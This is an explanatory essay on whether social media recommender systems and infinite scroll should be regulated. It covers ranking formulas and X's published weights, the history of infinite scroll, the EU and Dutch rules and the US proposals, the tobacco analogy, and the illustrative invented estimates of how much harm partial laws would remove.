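# Whether social media's harms justify regulating recommender systems and infinite scroll

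## How recommended and endless feeds work, and what the proposals would change

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X show most of their content in a feed, a column of posts or videos that users scroll through. The largest platforms use both a recommender system and infinite scroll. The recommender system is software that selects and orders posts by predicting what the user will respond to. Infinite scroll loads new content as the user nears the bottom, so the page has no end. Critics blame these two features for political hostility, poor mental health and hours that people wish they had spent on something else. Some want to ban both on large platforms, while others would settle for an off switch or a different default. Opponents of such rules think they would achieve little or do damage of their own.

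Legislators are already acting while the debate continues. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for lawmakers and product designers, counts more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 US states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and many of those soon faced court challenges. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has covered the largest platforms since 2023, already contains rules on recommender systems.

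A ranked feed orders posts by a recommender system's predictions and often includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Some platforms offer both, so it matters which one appears first. On X, formerly Twitter, the app opens to the ranked "For You" feed by default, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

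### How software builds a ranked feed

A large platform may hold billions of items, but a user will look at only a tiny fraction of them in a sitting, so the recommender system has to rule out nearly all of them. Moehring and colleagues describe a typical sequence, in which the platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough search then selects candidates that might interest the user. A slower model scores each candidate, and a final step adjusts the order, for instance to avoid repetition.

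The best public view of such a system comes from X, which released parts of its code in 2023, 2025 and 2026. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced how the 2025 code gathered about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opened For You. Some came from accounts the user followed, and the software found the rest using models of the user's interests and past interactions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructed the 2023 version, in which a neural network used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and earlier behaviour to estimate how likely the user was to like each candidate, repost it, reply to it, watch its video or react against it. Twitter reported in 2023 that the whole process ran about 5 billion times a day and took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

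To sort the candidates, the software has to turn each list of probabilities into a single number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The sum covers every kind of response the platform counts. The probability is the model's estimate of how likely one user is to respond that way to one post, and the weight is a number the platform picks for how much it values that response. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

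Here is an invented example with only two responses, in which a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. A friend posts some holiday photographs, and the model puts the chance of a like at 10% and the chance of a comment at 1%. The score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15, or 0.25. A stranger posts something provocative, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. That comes to 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 15, or 0.65. The stranger's post goes first, even though the user is only half as likely to like it, and even though the comment may well be an angry one. (People comment on things they dislike as well as things they like, which is why Moehring and colleagues class comments as an ambiguous signal.)

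The ranking depends heavily on the weights. If the probabilities stay the same but the weight of a comment is cut from 15 to 1, the friend's post ranks first, with a score of 0.11 to 0.09. The order flips at a weight of about 1.7. A more accurate model would therefore not settle which post belongs on top. Li and Gao likewise distinguish predicting how users will react, which is a forecasting task, from the weights, which are "a judgment made by the platform".

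For years outsiders could only guess at those judgments. Twitter published its weights in the spring of 2023, becoming the first major platform to do so, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, so a given chance of a reply was worth 27 times the same chance of a like. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the weights that X released in August 2026. The weight for a reply had fallen to 5, and the largest weight among the ordinary positive actions, 20, was for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere.

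The same list has negative weights, including −43.2 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for reporting a post. These weights multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a huge weight they would barely affect the score. In the invented example, a 0.25% chance of a report with a weight of −200 would take 0.5 off the stranger's score and leave it at 0.15, below the friend's. A platform that wanted to hold down provocative posts could do so with the same formula.

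X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. According to Antipov, it multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, and lowers the score of each additional post by the same author. The 0.75 multiplier would reduce the invented stranger's score from 0.65 to about 0.49, still well above the friend's. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X finally selects 35 posts from a few thousand candidates, but it is a weaker source because it is a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code.

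### Why the formula favours time and attention

A platform funded by advertising can show more ads to people who stay longer. Longer use also produces more data about them, which makes the ads better targeted and so more valuable. Moehring and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle. Managers pass the incentive on to product teams by rewarding short-term gains in usage. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, companies tune their feeds to increase figures such as session length and the number of return visits per day because these measure the attention they sell to advertisers.

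Platforms differ in how directly their rankings use viewing time. Moehring and colleagues report that TikTok's two key measures are whether users come back and how much time they spend. Twitter's 2023 formula did not predict how long a user would pause over a post. In the Knight First Amendment Institute piece, Narayanan approved of the omission because people will stare at trashy content they would never choose to share. X's 2026 code includes viewing time. By JOPR's reading, each predicted second adds 0.004 to the score, so about two minutes of predicted viewing add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

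Recommender systems don't have to maximize time spent, because the ranking formula can use any prediction. Some platforms survey users on whether a post was worth their time and train a model to predict the answers. Others score posts for how informative or toxic they are. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to rely more on deliberate signals like survey answers and less on clicks and idle scrolling. Advertising also gives platforms a reason to look beyond immediate engagement. Showing people ten near-identical videos in a row may keep them watching this evening but drive them away by next month, which is one reason platforms reorder feeds for variety. Platforms' commercial interests therefore overlap with users' interests, but people disagree about how much.

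Advertising also helps explain why feeds include posts from strangers. Early social feeds drew on the accounts a person had chosen to follow, so someone with a hundred friends would run out of new posts on most days. Adding strangers' posts removes that limit. TikTok built its service around them, choosing videos by what the user had watched before and paying little attention to whom the user followed. Narayanan calls it "an almost purely algorithm-driven platform" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Instagram responded with Reels in 2020 and YouTube with Shorts. On X, about half the posts the 2023 system considered for a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow. According to X, its 2026 system puts both kinds of post into a single pool, where one model ranks them together, so friends' posts compete with strangers'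 posts for the same slots.

### Infinite scroll

Before infinite scroll, websites split long lists into pages. Google divided its search results this way, forum software started a new page after a set number of posts, and the PhobosLab blog showed at most eight entries at a time (*“Load More” is not the Answer*, 2010). Readers had to click a page number or a "next" link at the bottom of each page to see more.

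Infinite scroll loads more content without the reader having to click. In *Release*, the web developer Paul Irish writes that the software will "pre-fetch content from a subsequent page" and add it to the page already open. A script tracks how far down the user has scrolled and, near the bottom, requests the next batch from the server and adds it below, usually before the user gets there. Coding Horror's *The End of Pagination* describes a milder version, in which the page grows only when the user presses a "show more" button.

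Infinite scroll began in image search. In *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing’s Image Search)*, Williams (2012) recounts how he, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago invented it at Microsoft in 2005 after looking at records of how people searched. In ordinary web search, users stayed on the first page of results for about 75% of queries. In image search the figure was 43%, and it reached 75% only when the team counted the first eight pages. Each page held about twenty pictures, so people had to click "next" repeatedly to see the images they wanted. One user looking for a chocolate cake had gone past page twenty. Microsoft filed for a patent on 14 February 2006 and released the feature that March. The patent, *Object search ui and dragging object results* (2010), refers to an "infinite scroll component", although the first version of the feature stopped at 1,000 images.

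A small company named Humanized arrived at much the same idea for its news reader. Aza Raskin, who worked on the reader, later claimed to have invented infinite scroll, but Microsoft's version appears to have come first. Raskin wrote in a July 2006 comment on *No more “more” pages?* (Matt, 2006), a post on the blog of the software firm 37signals, that people had referred his team to Microsoft's version after the team came up with its own. The two inventions therefore look independent.

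Much of the present dispute already appears in that post and the 64 comments under it, written years before anyone proposed a law. Atul Varma of Humanized objected to page breaks because they interrupt a reader's train of thought, and so give people "the opportunity to leave the site", which they often take. Microsoft reported with satisfaction that people now looked at more search results than before. A commenter named Bob thought the pause at the bottom of a page could be a good thing because it makes people think about what they are looking for. Regulators who restrict infinite scroll today share Bob's view of the pause. They classify infinite scroll, autoplay (the next video starts by itself) and streaks (counters that reward daily use) as "addictive design", their term for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use.

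The design suited Microsoft's users because they had a picture in mind and stopped when they found it. A person opening a social feed usually has no such target, so the task has no natural stopping point. The history doesn't show whether people keep scrolling because they enjoy it or because they fail to stop, which is an empirical question.

### One feature without the other

People tend to discuss recommender systems and infinite scroll together because the biggest apps combine them, but either can exist without the other. Williams pointed out in 2012 that Microsoft's search engine Bing had endless image results but split its web results into pages. Software ranked those web results too, putting the likeliest answers first. Endless scrolling can also work without a recommender system. Irish released a plugin that added it to ordinary WordPress blogs, which normally list posts by date, and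 Humanized's reader put large dates between items so that people could find their place in an endless list. An old-fashioned blog with a "next" link has neither feature.

A law can therefore restrict recommender systems without restricting infinite scroll, or the reverse. Removing the recommender system changes which posts the user sees, while removing infinite scroll leaves the same posts in the same order but requires a small action to load the next batch. The two are connected because an endless feed needs an endless supply of posts, which recommended posts from strangers provide. If a feed is restricted to the accounts a person follows, the scrolling may still be technically infinite, but the user soon reaches posts from yesterday that they have already read.

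### The range of possible rules

The proposals differ mainly in how strong they are. From weakest to strongest:

| Rule | Applied to the recommender system | Applied to infinite scroll |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The platform publishes the inputs and weights behind its ranking | The platform publishes how endless loading affects time spent |
| Off switch | The ranked feed stays on until the user turns it off | Endless loading stays on until the user turns it off |
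| Off by default | The user starts without a ranked feed and may turn one on | The feed stops at the end of a page unless the user chooses otherwise |
| Ban | The platform may not offer a ranked feed at all | The platform may not offer an endless feed at all |

Disclosure is meant to let researchers, journalists and regulators see what the platform has chosen, and it changes nothing on the screen. The DSA already requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. How much outsiders learn depends on what a company has to reveal, and publishing code can reveal little. Twitter kept its 2023 weights in a separate file, outside the code, because it changed them so often. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the public code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out, and the parts that filter and rank posts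 were among the hardest to inspect. X's August 2026 release contains much more, including working weights. Moehring and colleagues would also ask for experiments lasting a year or longer in which a group of users does not get the platform's design changes, with the overall results made public.

An off switch leaves the feature on for everyone who does nothing. The DSA also includes one, requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling, meaning data about the individual user. Many of the US state bills have a similar clause, usually with a chronological feed as the alternative. Turning the feature off by default gives users the same two options, but people who do nothing end up without it. A ban removes the choice, so a user who likes the ranked feed would have to find it on a platform outside the law's reach.

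A rule would need to define "off," which is difficult. A feed that shows everyone in the country the same hundred most popular posts uses no personal profiles, so it would seem to satisfy a rule against profiling, but it is very different from a chronological feed of friends' posts. A rule could instead allow only posts from accounts the user follows, but Moehring and colleagues note that a platform without a follow button would have no such posts to show. Search, spam filters and suggestions of people to follow also involve selection, so a ban would have to state which of them it covers.

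Some proposals do not fit on this scale because they keep the ranked feed but try to change its purpose. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, public health and minors, and it names recommender design as one source of those risks. Moehring and colleagues think platforms have options beyond today's feeds and chronological ones. They would require platforms to offer a recommender system built around what users value in the long run, and to make it the default for minors. If a platform knows too little about what is good for minors in the long run, they would make a feed without personalization the default instead. Others oppose nearly all of these proposals. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* sorts the main legislative approaches and argues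 that many of them threaten free speech.

A rule can protect everyone or only minors, and it can apply to all platforms or only large ones. A rule for minors alone restricts fewer people, but it works only if platforms can tell who is a minor, which may require checking adults' ages too. EU law sets its size threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Services that reach it become "very large online platforms" and take on extra duties, including offering recommendations without profiling. A size threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance and targets the feeds that reach the most people, but it also lets smaller services keep features that large ones can't offer.

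Public debate often conflates these rules with bans on children having accounts, such as the one Australia has had for under-16s since December 2025. An age ban restricts who may use a service but doesn't change its design, so a 17-year-old in Australia can still scroll the same ranked, endless feed. Under a rule on feeds for minors, a 14-year-old keeps their account, friends and messages, but their feed has an end or leaves out strangers' posts.

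## The case for banning them on large platforms

The case for a ban draws on a Dutch bill, a failed American one and a good deal of polemic about cigarettes and slot machines. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Ranked, endless feeds impose externalities, which are costs to people other than the user, and self-control costs, which fall on users who scroll more than they themselves want to.
2. Companies that sell attention to advertisers will not repair their feeds voluntarily, because a company that did so alone would lose users to its rivals.
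3. Individuals cannot escape these costs by opting out.
4. A rule about design removes the cause of the costs, and no official has to judge any post.
5. So the law should stop large platforms from offering either feature.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the first four statements. Someone could accept them and still prefer to switch the features off by default, or think people would lose more from a ban than they gained. A complete argument must also show that the harm exceeds the benefits and that milder rules would leave most of the harm in place.

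### The steps of the argument

Joel Wertheimer, an American civil rights lawyer, argues for the first premise in The Argument's *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco*. One possible externality is political. If feeds make voters angrier and worse informed, people who never open the apps still live under the governments those voters elect. There may also be a social externality. Wertheimer cites a study in which TikTok and Instagram substantially harmed people who stayed off them, so many joined for fear of missing out even though they would have preferred not to. He also describes problems of self-control, in which a "higher-level self" would like to cut down but a baser self keeps scrolling.

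Wertheimer expects the problem to get worse. Software trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward, has beaten the best human players at chess and Go. Time spent in an app is as easy to measure as a win at chess, so he thinks computers will master human attention as well. This is a good reason to expect feeds to get better at holding people, but a weaker reason to expect harm, because people who watch for another twenty minutes may be enjoying it rather than losing, as the chess players did. To show that the problem will get worse, he would need evidence that people would rather have stopped.

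Advocates of a ban can argue that an endless feed makes it much easier for people to give in to desires that are bad for them, without claiming that it controls anyone. This argument is compatible with the technology writer Max Read's view in *Platform Temperance*. He finds talk of platforms "manipulating" their users unsatisfying because it assumes an innocent desire that the software then corrupts. Most people know from experience that they want things that are bad for them, and that they sometimes resist and sometimes give in.

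Infinite scroll doesn't choose posts, so it can hardly make people more hostile to their political opponents except by keeping them in the feed longer. The case against it rests almost entirely on the claim that it makes people scroll more than they want to. A recommender system could cause both kinds of harm. If people turned out to scroll about as much as they want to, most of the argument for banning infinite scroll would fail, but the political argument against ranked feeds would still apply.

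The best recent evidence for the second premise comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 US states that it had designed features to addict children, according to the AP report in Gulf News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta also accepted daily time limits and night-time blocks for teenagers, but said "we cannot do it alone" and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures (Meta, 2026). About 30% of the money will reach the states only if those two rivals introduce similar protections and pay a matching sum between them.

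A company that thought restraint would cost it nothing would have little reason to insist on such terms. Meta also benefits if its competitors carry the same burden, so its word isn't disinterested. The payments do little to change the incentive, since they come to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The settlement also lets Meta keep the ranked feed. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports that teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, and that parents can make either one the default.

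Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, complained in the group's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that design that captures attention is "the business model working as intended". This supports the premise about voluntary repair, but it is also a problem for the ban. A company barred from using infinite scroll still earns more when people stay longer, so it will look for other ways to keep them, such as more notifications or videos that end on a cliffhanger. A ban on two features would therefore need either updates or a definition broad enough to cover the features that replace them.

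The third premise is that users can't solve the problem on their own. In DutchNews.nl's *Addictive online platforms like "one-armed bandits"* (2023), Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, compared the big apps to slot machines and argued that self-discipline is no protection against them. She wanted companies to remove endless scrolling and autoplay, and to warn users after 30 minutes of continuous use. Even a user with perfect self-discipline can solve only part of the problem. A teenager who deletes Instagram frees up her evenings, but she loses touch with classmates who still use it, and their feeds stay the same. A law could change the feed for the whole class at once and let them keep in touch on the app.

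A design rule is appealing because it applies equally to a recipe, a rant and a political broadcast. Wertheimer contrasts this neutrality with a law against algorithms that promote "medical misinformation", under which the government would have to decide what counts as misinformation. No one would have to judge whether posts are true or decent to enforce page breaks or a chronological feed. Opponents reply that selecting and ordering posts is itself a form of speech, an objection that American courts take seriously.

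### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Wertheimer argues that "the problem with Big Tobacco was that cigarettes were too cheap." Antitrust law in its traditional form focuses on whether a dominant company can keep its prices up. A cigarette monopoly that overcharged would have reduced smoking, and breaking it up would have made cigarettes cheaper. Social media is free to use, and its makers already compete fiercely. TikTok upended Meta's dominance, and Meta's Reels, TikTok and YouTube now compete for the same viewers. Splitting up Meta would add another competitor for people's time. In Wertheimer's view, the platforms "are big because they are a problem", so antitrust law would address their size but not its cause.

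A commenter under Read's essay thought this was too lenient on the companies and asked how the harm could reach such a scale if they were smaller. The commenter has a point, because the fear of missing out depends on everyone being on the same platform. A market split among smaller companies might relieve some of the pressure to join, but it wouldn't give those companies a reason to want less of their users' time.

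Much of the comparison with tobacco is sound. Many smokers wanted to quit and couldn't, and their smoke harmed the people around them. The legal history has also begun to look similar. According to a Miami Herald column, litigation, regulation and public opinion weakened Big Tobacco in the 1990s. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks (Scientific American, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million, and the companies have appealed.

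The comparison with cigarettes is much weaker on what the product does to people. Every cigarette delivers carcinogens, but a feed has no such ingredient, and an hour of woodworking videos may do far less damage than an hour of crash-diet videos. Scientific American also notes evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on overall well-being than those who don't use it. That doesn't prove that moderate use is good for them, since teenagers with more friends may simply have more reason to log on. Still, nobody would expect this pattern if social media were harmful at any dose, and if moderate use is harmless, the natural target for regulation is excessive use.

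A ban would also put some benefits of feeds at risk. Some of these come from the recommender system itself, which can show a person with a rare illness a video by a stranger who has the same one. Posts are also speech, unlike cigarettes, as another of Read's commenters objected. The commenter thought the right precedent for a campaign against online "slop" was the fascist censorship of degenerate art, not the temperance movement against alcohol. This objection has some force against laws that single out worthless content, but it is hard to apply to a rule that makes people press a button to see the next page.

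Most governments never banned cigarettes, which is awkward for anyone who wants a ban. As Wertheimer says, "We taxed and regulated their use." A closer parallel might be the EU's 2020 ban on menthol cigarettes, which removed a feature that made smoking easier but left ordinary cigarettes on sale. A ban on infinite scroll would likewise leave Instagram legal but remove one of the things that make it easy to overuse.

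Wertheimer wants to amend Section 230 rather than impose a ban. Section 230 is the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and under his proposal it would no longer cover platforms that promote posts with reinforcement learning. Message boards, Wikipedia and chronological feeds would keep their protection. Platforms could still rank posts, but people harmed by their recommendations could sue. Liability would make ranked feeds more expensive to run, and if it made them expensive enough, the effect would be much the same as a ban. But lawsuits suit some harms better than others, because a court needs a plaintiff with a provable injury. A family may have such an injury after a child's death, but a country whose politics have become nastier does not. A general rule is better suited to harm spread thinly over millions of people.

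Read finds Wertheimer's logic broadly persuasive and sees it as part of a movement, "Platform Temperance", that attacks technology companies on grounds of health and morality more than size and power. The movement includes Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, who compares the companies to opioid makers, and Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman who wants to tax them. Read shares much of the movement's disgust but worries about where it could lead, because the progressive movements of the late 19th century produced moral panics as well as sensible reforms.

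Read's example is TikTok. People worried about Chinese influence and pro-Palestinian posts started the campaign to ban the app or force its sale, and many liberals welcomed the campaign simply because they thought the app was bad for people. When Read wrote, the app was apparently about to be sold cheaply to a group of right-wing businessmen. A ban on named features in every large app would be harder to abuse this way because it wouldn't transfer anything to anyone. The risk is greater if a law forbids "manipulative" design in general and lets officials decide what that means.

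### The Dutch bill

On 2 November 2026, Barbara Kathmann, a Dutch MP for Progressief Nederland (PRO), submitted the bill that comes closest to a general ban in any legislature. As Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Banning the infinite scroll*, it would class manipulative features of online platforms as "unfair commercial practices", which Dutch consumer law already forbids. Kathmann argues that the current rules suit physical products. "If a doll is unsafe, we take it off the market," she said, adding that an unsafe platform should be redesigned.

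According to the Dutch news agency ANP's account in Nieuws.nl's *PRO wil verslavende algoritmes wettelijk verbieden* (2026) ("PRO wants a legal ban on addictive algorithms"), the practices listed in the bill include removing every intuitive moment at which a person might finish or stop a task. That is a fair description of infinite scroll. The bill also lists asking consumers the same question again after they have already chosen. Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes law banning 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026) adds autoplay and "manipulative algorithms".

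The word "manipulative" leaves it unclear how far the bill would restrict recommender systems. A platform could argue that it ranks posts without manipulating anybody. Kathmann has targeted ranking before. *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Kathmann* (2023), a parliamentary motion, blamed click-based recommendation algorithms for spreading disinformation and hatred and for encouraging addictive use. Her 2025 motion, *Motie van het lid Kathmann c.s.*, described endless scrolling and autoplay as the most harmful design features. The new bill would probably end infinite scroll in the Netherlands, but it may leave many ranked feeds in place.

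The bill is also broader in that it covers online services in general, including games, dating apps, streaming services and chatbots, and no press account mentions a size threshold. It may shift the burden of proof, requiring services to show that their designs are fair, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch MP Seeks to Classify Manipulative Online Design* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Press coverage gives few such details, and Netkwesties' *Sociaal net van De Waag en wetsvoorstel Barbara Kathmann tegen big tech* complained that no news outlet had looked into the bill's content.

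Consumer law is a clever but difficult route. Bird & Bird's *Netherlands*, a law firm's briefing on the Dutch consumer regulator, explains that EU consumer law concentrates on transactions and people's finances. It does much less to protect their time, and someone who loses an evening to a free app has lost no money. Kathmann wants to protect both. In Joop's *PRO bindt de strijd aan met Big Tech*, she says the tricks that get people addicted, make them spend money and keep them online far too long must all go. EU law could also limit what she can do, because the directive on unfair commercial practices sets a standard that member states generally may not exceed. Companies could therefore challenge a longer Dutch list of unfair practices.

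The bill still needs a majority in both chambers of parliament. Kathmann would prefer a European rule but thinks it would take too long, and she is working with MPs in seven other EU countries who want similar laws. In 2023, Van Sparrentak won a majority in the European Parliament for a report on addictive design, *Verslavend ontwerp van onlinediensten en consumentenbescherming op de interne markt* (2023). Three years later, the European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, had still not responded, according to NPO Radio 1's *Politiek met Kee en PRO over verslavende algoritmes en het trage Brussel* (2026). The Commission scheduled its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, covering addictive design among other things, for autumn 2026.

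A much earlier American attempt came in 2019, when Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology (SMART) Act. It would have banned infinite scroll, autoplay and rewards for engagement such as Snapchat's streaks, according to The Asian Age's *Social media apps with infinite scrolling and addictive autoplay videos*. It would not have restricted ranking. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2021.

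### Why only large platforms

Advocates of limiting a ban to large platforms argue that a feed can sway an election only if a great many voters see it, and that people feel forced to join an app only when everyone they know is already there. Large companies can also bear the cost of compliance more easily, and a couple of dozen companies are easier to police than thousands. Wertheimer argues that a firm with no money is "judgment-proof" because its victims cannot collect damages, whereas Meta can pay. Exempting small services would also let adults who like ranked feeds use them there.

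But exempting small platforms gives up part of the argument for a ban. Regulators don't let small toymakers sell dangerous dolls, so the exemption implies that an endless ranked feed isn't dangerous in itself and that much of the harm comes from scale. That reasoning makes sense for externalities but little sense for self-control problems, because a person who loses three hours a night to an app with two million users loses as much time as someone who spends those hours on TikTok. Kathmann's broader bill is more consistent on this point.

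The size limit also leaves room for substitution, in which users move to another app when the law restricts the first. A rival below the limit could advertise the feed that Instagram may no longer offer. If it grew too large, it would have to drop the feature as well, so no single service could keep a mass audience that way. That might be enough for an advocate worried about elections, but it shouldn't satisfy one worried about how much time people spend scrolling, since a dozen smaller apps could take up just as much of it.

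### The factual claims behind the case

The political argument holds only if ranked feeds make politics worse than chronological feeds would, and by enough to matter to people who don't use them. A field experiment that randomly assigns real users to different feeds can test part of this. If people who spent months with a chronological feed felt just as hostile towards the other side as people with a ranked feed, the harm to non-users would look a good deal smaller. The mental health argument holds only if the feeds cause distress, rather than just attracting people who are already unhappy. The self-control argument holds only if people scroll more than they themselves want to.

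Even if all of this is true, a ban could fail because users might spend the same hours on a smaller app or a streaming service. To be justified, a ban would also have to work substantially better than a rule that switched the features off by default, since that rule would let people who like their feeds turn them back on with a few taps.

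## The case for a partial law

A law can be worth passing even if it removes only some of the harm that ranked, endless feeds do. If a milder law did half as much good as a ban but let people who enjoy their feeds keep them, many people would prefer it, and it would probably be easier to pass.

A law can be partial in three ways. It can cover only large platforms, protect only some users (nearly always minors), or apply to everyone but require an off switch or an off-by-default setting instead of a ban. Most proposals combine these limits, which makes it hard to see how much each one weakens the law. Exempting small platforms probably weakens it only a little, but relying on an off switch can remove nearly all of its effect.

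### Off switches and defaults

Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, argued in Policy Options in 2024 that Canada should follow the EU and let people opt out of algorithmic feeds. He compares these feeds to slot machines, whose random winnings train players to expect another win soon. If he is right, an opt-out is an odd remedy, because it relies on hooked users to find the setting.

Turning the recommended feed off by default shifts that effort to the people who want it. Fight for the Future (2026), an American digital rights group, drafted a model bill for Massachusetts on this principle. Adults and children would start with a feed built only from accounts they had chosen and preferences they had stated, with infinite scroll and autoplay off. Users could change any of these defaults. Each new user would have to acknowledge a warning about the effects of social media on health, and minors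 would have to acknowledge another before changing the defaults.

The bill would also forbid platforms to offer a worse or more expensive service to people who leave the features off. Otherwise, a company could make the default version so dull that users turned the features on. A platform could be fined up to $5,000 for each account on which it broke the rules, so violations on 200,000 accounts could cost it up to $1 billion.

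*Safe by Default*, which the campaign coalition People vs. Big Tech prepared with the Polish digital rights foundation Panoptykon, proposes a stricter rule for infinite scroll than for recommender systems. Very large online platforms would turn off behavioural profiling by default, so they would stop inferring people's interests from what they watch and click. The default feed could still be personalised, but only with information people gave for that purpose, such as a list of interests or a tap on "show me less". The platforms would remove infinite scroll and autoplay altogether. There is some logic to being stricter about scrolling, because people may have good reasons to want recommendations based on their behaviour, whereas pressing a button to see more posts takes very little effort.

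The coalition also wants platforms to stop ranking for engagement and to let outside companies supply alternative feeds. It accepts that changes to recommender systems could cause new harms and says platforms should test the changes first.

### Which users and which platforms

Rules for minors have support in both American parties. Project 2029, a Democratic effort to write an agenda for a future president, would ban infinite scroll and autoplay for minors, according to Columbia Gorge News. Republican Rep. Guthrie's office (2026) proposed to stop platforms from giving minors personalized feeds by default.

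The Integrity Institute, a group of more than 350 specialists in platform safety, keeps a catalogue of possible reforms. One entry, *Ban Proactive Content Recommendation*, would prohibit infinite feeds only for children and give adults a universal opt-out. Its contributor asks for "targeted, narrow legislation" and admits that the idea is highly controversial. The institute endorses no legislation, so the entry isn't its official policy. The institute's *Child Safety Online* argues that lists of compulsory features won't suit every platform or cover new harms. It Instead favors requiring audits and transparency and protecting whistleblowers, so that safety staff have more influence inside the companies.

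Strict rules for minors are hard to enforce, as Australia's ban on accounts has shown. The country's online safety regulator found that seven in ten under-16s still had accounts months after the ban began (reported in Iorio, 2026, *To protect kids online, don't ban them from social media. Regulate design*). A child whom the platform takes for an adult would also get the adult feed. To avoid this, *Child Safety Online* suggests treating every account as a child's until its owner chooses otherwise. EPIC has drafted a similar model bill, which would turn off surveillance-based feeds by default for all users, make them available to adults on request, and not require age checks.

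Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026) raise a deeper objection to protecting only minors in *Breaking the extractive digital business model*. They point out that feeds can harm children through other people, even when the children are offline. A 12-year-old with no phone still has parents, teachers and friends who use these apps. The two wrote for EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, which wants features that reward time or spending turned off by default for everyone.

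They also want the rules to cover digital services generally, because a law confined to the biggest firms leaves the others free to manipulate people. Fight for the Future's bill, by contrast, covers only platforms with at least 100 million monthly users worldwide and $1 billion in yearly revenue. The group complains that an earlier Massachusetts text was broad enough to include Wikipedia. Requiring both thresholds is generous, since a service with 300 million users and $900 million in revenue would be exempt.

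The Integrity Institute's *Recommendation* adds a technical reason for concentrating on large platforms. Accurate recommendations need a lot of data and investment, so smaller platforms struggle to build them. If that is right, the exempt services would mostly have feeds that are worse at holding people's attention. But a ban could weaken this reason over time, because investors would have more to gain from building a good feed on a service below the limit.

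### How much harm a partial law removes

A simple formula shows how these limits combine:

share of harm removed = share of harm on covered platforms × share of users for whom the feature is off × share of harm the feature causes × (1 − substitution)

Nobody knows the true values, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 90% of the harm happens on large platforms and the feature causes 40% of that. The other 60%, such as bullying by classmates, would happen with any kind of feed. Suppose also that substitution, meaning people moving to other apps or features, cancels a quarter of the gain.

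| Law for large platforms | Users with the feature off | Calculation | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100% | 0.9 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.75 | 27% |
| Off by default | 60% | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.75 | 16% |
| Off switch | 5% | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.75 | about 1% |

Extending the ban to every platform would raise the result by only 3 percentage points, from 27% to 30%, while replacing the ban with an off switch would lower it by about 26 points. A ban that exempted platforms responsible for 46% of the harm would still do as well as the default in the table.

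The comparison slightly understates how much harm reduction is lost to the size limit, because people would have fewer apps to switch to if the law covered them all. If substitution then fell from 25% to 15%, a ban on all platforms would remove 34% of the harm, and the size limit would lower that by 7 points instead of 3. That is still less than the 11 points lost by moving from a ban to a default. Substitution might also be lower with the off switch, since people who choose to turn a feed off have less reason to look for another. But even with no substitution, the off switch would remove less than 2% of the harm.

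How effective a law for minors looks depends on which harm one counts. With the same numbers, a perfectly enforced ban for minors removes 27% of the harm to minors, or about 7% of all the harm if minors suffer a quarter of it. It would do even less about political hostility, because almost all voters would keep the same feeds.

The 40% assumed for the feature's share of the harm is the hardest number to replace with a measured one. epicenter.works' 2023 briefing *Fixing Recommender Systems* cites figures that seem to support a higher share. According to an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups. In a Mozilla study, 71% of the YouTube videos that volunteers reported as harmful had reached them through recommendations.

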